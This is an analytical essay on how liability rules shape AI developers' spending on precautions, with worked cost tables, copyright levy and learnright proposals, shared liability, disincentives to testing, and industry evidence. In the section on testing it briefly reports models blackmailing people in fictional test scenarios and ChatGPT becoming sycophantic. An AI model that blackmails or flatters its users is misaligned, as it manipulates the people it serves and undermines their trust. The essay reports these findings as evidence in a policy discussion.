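The experiments suggest which precautions work, but a developer still has to decide which to pay for. Liability affects that decision by making the developer pay for harm that would otherwise fall on someone else. Economists have a simple model of this effect that gives fairly clear predictions about training-side and output-side rules, but the evidence that developers behave as predicted is much weaker.

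### The basic model

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard version. A firm spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm an accident does. The total cost to society is

x + p(x) × h

Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm it causes, so a firm that minimises its costs chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. Under negligence, the firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court sets its standard at the best level, the firm meets it to avoid paying, and so takes the same level of care as under strict liability.

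Suppose a chatbot would cause harm of 20 if its developer took no precautions (all figures are invented and in millions of dollars). The developer can clean the training data for 4, add an output filter for 3, or do both for 7. The penalty in the table is a fine of 5 for training on uncleaned data.

| Precautions | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total cost | Developer's cost if it pays half the harm | Developer's cost with the penalty alone | Developer's cost with half the harm and the penalty |
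|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Clean the data | 4 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Output filter | 3 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Both | 7 | 3 | 10 | 8.5 | 7 | 8.5 |

Total cost is lowest when a developer takes both precautions. A developer that pays for all the harm its outputs cause will therefore take both, including cleaning its data, even though no court asks about the data.

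An advantage of strict liability over negligence is that it gives developers a reason to take precautions that courts can't observe. Shavell points out that a court can't include such precautions, like how often a driver checks the mirror, in its standard of care. A court may never learn how carefully a developer screened billions of documents. Under negligence, the developer could screen them carelessly and avoid liability, while under strict liability it would pay for the resulting harm.

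Negligence also gives a developer too little reason to hold back a product. Both precautions together cost 7 and leave harm of 3, so a careful developer pays 7 under negligence and 10 under strict liability. If the chatbot earns the developer 8, it will release it under negligence, although the total cost is 10. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can treat the decision to release a dangerous model as careless in itself, and that many of a model's benefits go to people who never pay the developer. If those people gain 5, the release is worth 13 to society, and strict liability would wrongly prevent it.

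### When developers pay for only part of the harm

Developers rarely pay for all the harm. Some victims don't know which model was involved, some lose too little to justify a lawsuit, and some can't prove causation. If the developer in the example expects to pay for half the harm, it buys only the filter, because that costs it 7 and buying both would cost it 8.5.

A developer that pays half the cost of the harm drops the cleaning because the two precautions overlap. Once the filter is in place, cleaning reduces the harm by only 5, from 8 to 3. Cleaning costs 4, so society gains from it, but it saves the developer only 2.5. On these figures, the developer cleans its data only if it expects to pay for more than 80% of the harm, and it doesn't even buy the filter if it expects to pay for less than 25%.

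The penalty applies to training, and on its own it has the opposite fault. The developer spends 4 on cleaning its data to avoid a penalty of 5, but it spends nothing on preventing harmful output because it owes nothing for what the chatbot says. If the developer also has to pay half of the output liability, it buys both precautions.

This agrees with a more general result in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either. Liability falls short because some firms avoid being sued or can't pay, and regulation falls short because the regulator knows too little about the risk.

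The regulator's ignorance can make the penalty wasteful in the example. If cleaning costs 6 instead of 4, the filter alone is best, at a total cost of 11 against 12 for both cleaning and the filter. But a developer that pays for half the harm and faces the penalty would still buy both, because that costs it 10.5 and the filter alone would cost it 12.

A smaller penalty would avoid this. Cleaning prevents 5 in harm that the filter doesn't stop, but the developer would pay for only half of that harm. A penalty of 2.5 makes up the difference, so the developer cleans when cleaning costs 4 but not when it costs 6. To set this penalty, the regulator needs to know how much harm cleaning prevents, but not what cleaning costs. The amount prevented varies with the kind of harm, because filtering training data has worked better against dangerous facts than against bad behaviour. If a court knew that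 developers were paying for only half the harm, it could also get the right result without a penalty by doubling the damages.

With open weights, the developer can't impose a filter, so it can either do nothing, at a total cost of 20, or clean the data, at a total cost of 16. Cleaning is better overall, but a developer that pays half the harm would pay 10 either way. This is the easiest case for a training-side rule, since even a small penalty for not cleaning would make cleaning the cheaper option for the developer.

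The developer also chooses whether to publish the weights. Ramakrishnan notes that victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if anyone could download it, whereas a closed model's interface can log requests. If publishing the weights cut the developer's share of the harm from a half to a quarter, the developer would do nothing and expect to pay 5, less than the 7 it would spend on a closed model with a filter. The total cost to society would rise from 11 to 20. Open weights have benefits that this example leaves out, but the difficulty of tracing harm is a bad reason to publish them.

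### The case for charging outputs

Some copyright scholars would let developers train freely and make them pay later. Senftleben (2025), in *Win-Win*, argues that if developers must instead clear rights before training, they will make deals mainly with large publishers and record companies. The owner of a small catalogue can hardly persuade a developer that a few extra works will make a difference. Models would then learn mostly from mainstream work and produce more of it.

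He proposes a payment modelled on broadcasting. In many countries, a radio station can play a commercial record without the performers' permission but has to pay for it. A provider whose system can produce substitutes for human work would likewise pay a share of its revenue to collecting societies, which would use the money to support authors and artists.

The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson expects such schemes to be difficult to run, spend much of their revenue on administration and pay individual authors very little. Senftleben answers that a collecting society can distribute the money by genre or put it into cultural funds, without calculating what each book contributed. This is workable, but the scheme no longer compensates particular authors for the use of their work.

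Because the payment is also not liability for a harmful output, a developer would owe the same share of revenue whether its filter blocked every copied passage or none. The scheme therefore gives the developer no reason to buy a filter. It may help human authors compete by making machine-written work more expensive, but copyright owners would still need ordinary infringement claims to deter copying.

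Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose a different test, under which an output infringes a work if the model could not have produced the output without training on that work. They represent works as points in space. In the simplest version, the space is a line, and a model can produce anything between the works it was trained on. If those works are at 0 and 1, almost every output depends on both. If works at 0.1 and 0.9 are added, the model can still produce anything from 0.1 to 0.9 when any one of the four works is removed, so 80% of its range is free of infringement.

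Adding works never shrinks the set of permitted outputs, so a developer has a reason to train on as many similar works as possible, making no single author essential. Liang and Lu prove that if very unusual works are rare enough, the permitted share of outputs approaches 100% as the collection grows. In fields with regular breakthroughs, however, some outputs may always depend on particular works. A pioneering novelist might keep a claim that most writers of genre fiction would lose. Authors would also do better to sue as a group, because a model may be able to produce the same output without any one author's works but not without all of theirs.

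### The case for charging training

The main economic argument for copyright rules on training is that they give rights holders something to sell. The Conversation's *AI companies want copyright exemptions* (2025), written about New Zealand, points out that licensing requires authors' consent, different contracts for different developers, and systems for monitoring use. Nobody will pay to build all this if developers can use the works for free. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) go further and propose a "learnright", an exclusive right to license a work for AI training. They worry that an artist with a distinctive style may be unable to sell new work once a machine can imitate it cheaply.

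A learnright would cover cases that output liability misses, since imitating a style does not normally infringe copyright. It would also apply to open-weight models. But developers would pay for using a work whether or not the use did harm, so the fee would be a price more than a penalty for carelessness. A developer could pay every licence fee and still release a model that defames people.

Whether the price is worth charging depends on how much new human work developers need. Yang and Zhang (2024) model this over time in *Generative AI and Copyright*. According to Liang and Lu's summary, they find that generous fair use can benefit society when training data are plentiful but does harm when new human work is scarce. Liang and Lu also describe work by the economist Joshua Gans, who distinguishes small models trained on identifiable collections from large ones trained on the web. Copyright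 protection is beneficial for small models because their developers can negotiate licences. For large models, advance licensing is impractical, so he suggests permitting training but letting copyright owners claim compensation if it harms them.

Outside copyright, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, argue that the law should focus on inputs because data largely determine what a system does. If a firm is liable when its system breaks the law, it has to know what it trained on and how to retrain the system. But they are sceptical of direct rules on data quality, and criticised the draft AI Act for requiring data to be complete and free of errors, because nobody can check that without already knowing the truth the data should represent. (The final Act requires this only as far as possible.) They would instead use liability for unlawful results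 to make developers take care of their data, which is close to what full output liability does in the worked example.

*Regulating inputs, underestimating outcomes*, a paper in Internet Policy Review, makes the opposite criticism of the AI Act, arguing that it has rules about lawful training data but too few about who is responsible for infringing outputs.

### The case for sharing liability

Kretschmer and colleagues divide liability according to who can prevent the problem. They ask how often a system is updated, and whether its data become unreliable because the world changes or because somebody manipulates them.

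| Source of the data problem | System deployed once | System continually updated |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes | Developer | Developer |
| Someone manipulates the data or the system | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

Their example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. If the country redesigns its plates, the developer should supply an update. If a driver uses a fake plate, the car park operator should bear the loss. With a chatbot that learns from its users, both the model's developer and the firm that runs the product have to guard against people feeding it bad data. They would also require the developer of such a system to correct unlawful results quickly, and would not let it pass this duty to its customers by contract. For open-source models, they would put liability first on whoever adapts the model to a particular use.

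Firms may struggle to sort this out themselves, because a customer that buys access to a model usually cannot inspect its training data. Suppose that in the worked example a separate deployer controls the filter and pays for all the harm. With the filter in place, cleaner data would save the deployer 5, so it should be willing to pay the developer the 4 that cleaning costs. But it has to know that the developer actually cleaned the data. Joint liability gives the developer its own reason to do so, though each firm may still hope that the other will end up paying.

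At a 2025 conference reported by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, the lawyer Van Lindberg argued that users should be responsible when their prompts make a model reproduce protected text, because this often takes a deliberately constructed prompt. Simone Procas, a lawyer for the New York Times, replied that users could not obtain the text unless the developer had trained on it, and that they may infringe without meaning to. Lindberg's argument fits a user who spends hours extracting a novel, but not GEMA's lawyers, who got song lyrics from ChatGPT by asking for them.

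### Whether liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers, though it is meant to encourage them. Test results may help a victim prove that a model caused an injury, and they show that the developer knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. A developer that does not test has no such records. Liability has discouraged testing of toxic chemicals in the same way, but he thinks the problem is more worrying in AI because outsiders rely so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He doubts that strict liability would fix this, because evidence of causation would still hurt the developer and juries could still award punitive damages.

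The argument is strongest when a danger is expensive to fix. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of containing a flaw that would cause harm of 20, and the developer expects to pay for half of that harm. If it does not test, its expected cost is 2. Testing costs 1. If a fix costs 3, testing and fixing any flaw costs 1.6 on average, so the developer tests. If a fix costs 12, the average rises to 3.4, so the developer does not test, even though testing and fixing would cost society less than the expected harm of 4. A developer that tested, found the flaw and did not fix it would be in the worst position, because its own records would be evidence against it.

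Testing can also help a developer defend itself in court. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said that it had thoroughly tested GPT-4o, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. A developer that had run no tests could not use that defence. If courts let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, as Ramakrishnan recommends, not knowing about a model's faults will protect its developer less.

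Developers do publish damaging findings about their own models. OpenAI described how its training had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and Anthropic has reported blackmail by its models in fictional test scenarios. These reports make it unlikely that fear of lawsuits stops all investigation. But they don't show how many tests developers chose not to run or how many results they kept private, so liability may still reduce testing.

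Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harms, disclose them, or hire independent investigators. Directors could also be personally liable for these failures after a catastrophe. He doubts these changes would be enough, and concludes that governments or independent experts need the power to check that developers are investigating risks before anyone is hurt.

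### Losses larger than the developer

A firm cannot pay more in damages than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Any harm beyond the value of their assets costs them nothing extra, so they take too little care.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability. A careful developer can hope to avoid liability under negligence, but under strict liability it would lose everything after a catastrophe, however careful it had been. His example is a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause $200 billion in harm. The table, in millions of dollars, shows his figures for costs and risks and others calculated from them.

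| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Total cost | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive measures are best for society by a wide margin, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic ones. A negligence rule can improve on this. If courts require the advanced measures, the developer can spend 50 on them and owe nothing, which is cheaper than 60.

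But the example does not support his view that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures. If courts require those, compliance costs 200, and the developer would rather take the basic measures and accept a 1% chance of ruin. Requiring the comprehensive measures would then produce less safety than requiring the advanced ones. The ranking of the two rules is also disputed. Most of a developer's precautions cost money, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence does when care costs money rather than effort.

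Ramakrishnan adds that a company facing a ruinous judgment may take larger risks while it waits for the verdict. A successful new model would save the company, which has little left to lose if the model causes another disaster.

Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims. Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that it leads customers to take more care if insurers can see how careful they are and charge accordingly, but weakens their incentive to be careful if insurers can't. It may also keep firms with few assets out of the market even when their products would be worth having.

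Fixed costs are a further problem for small developers. A chatbot with a tenth of the users in the first example might do harm of 2 instead of 20, yet cleaning the data could still cost nearly 4. Cleaning would cost more than all the harm it could prevent, but a flat penalty of 5 would force the developer to do it. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that a heavy burden on developers favours large firms, which can carry legal risk more easily. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* raises the same concern about licence fees. A penalty that rises with the number of users would reduce the problem. Exempting small firms entirely would be unsafe, because they can release dangerous models and are less likely to be able to pay for the damage.

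Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they are likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more than regulators, which favours liability, but the harm could be enormous or untraceable, which favours regulation. This suggests relying on liability for most everyday injuries and adding regulation for catastrophes.

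### What developers have bought

The best evidence that a legal rule changed a developer's spending concerns printed books. Anthropic began buying and scanning books some months before Andrea Bartz sued, and the court's opinion records that the company had become less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons". Such direct evidence of motive is rare. Anthropic bought lawful copies, many of them second-hand, so the money went to booksellers and scanning contractors, and often none went to authors. So a rule about how developers acquire books does not necessarily create a market for licences.

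The evidence on data licensing is more ambiguous. The New York Times has licensed its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI, which fits the theory that the risk of a lawsuit makes a licence worth buying. Public Knowledge lists other motives, including access to material that developers could not otherwise get, joint products, and exclusive rights. The threat of liability could have influenced OpenAI's July 2023 deal with the Associated Press, but no American court had yet ruled on training a chatbot. A better test would be whether licence prices fell after June 2025, when two judges refused to count lost licence fees against developers, but most contracts are secret, so outsiders can't easily check.

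Legal rulings can move prices. Yang and Zhang cite a study that found prices for AI-generated art projects on large freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after an American court held that such art could not be copyrighted. But that ruling concerned who owns an output, not who is liable for it.

Customer indemnities are promises to pay if someone sues the customer. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over its Copilot tools and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement, provided they used the product's built-in filters. Google and OpenAI made similar promises that autumn. Microsoft's condition links its legal exposure to an output filter, as the model predicts. But the promises also helped to sell the products and would cost little if few customers were sued, so they are weak evidence of how much the companies spent on making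 infringement less likely.

Warnings are the cheapest precaution. They helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's claim, but ChatGPT had carried them since its launch, so the ruling cannot be why OpenAI added them. If the model is right, developers will favour a warning wherever it reduces what they pay, even if it prevents little harm. This preference should be weaker in the EU, where warnings protect developers less.

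Developers have also worked to reduce hallucinations, but they would have done so without any libel suits, because customers want correct answers. The case of Brian Hood is better evidence of the effect of liability. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as guilty in a bribery scandal. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would break off an answer instead of printing his name, which blocked true statements about him as well as false ones. The connection with his complaint is an inference, but a developer threatened with a suit by one person would be expected to filter that person's name, since a filter costs almost nothing and retraining is expensive.

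Insurers have become more cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers may refuse to cover AI even if it isn't unusually dangerous, because they lack past claims from which to set a price or because one faulty model could injure thousands of customers at once. But insurers that exclude AI have no reason to inspect a developer's precautions or reward good ones with lower premiums, and if a small developer can't pay a victim, there may be nobody else who will.
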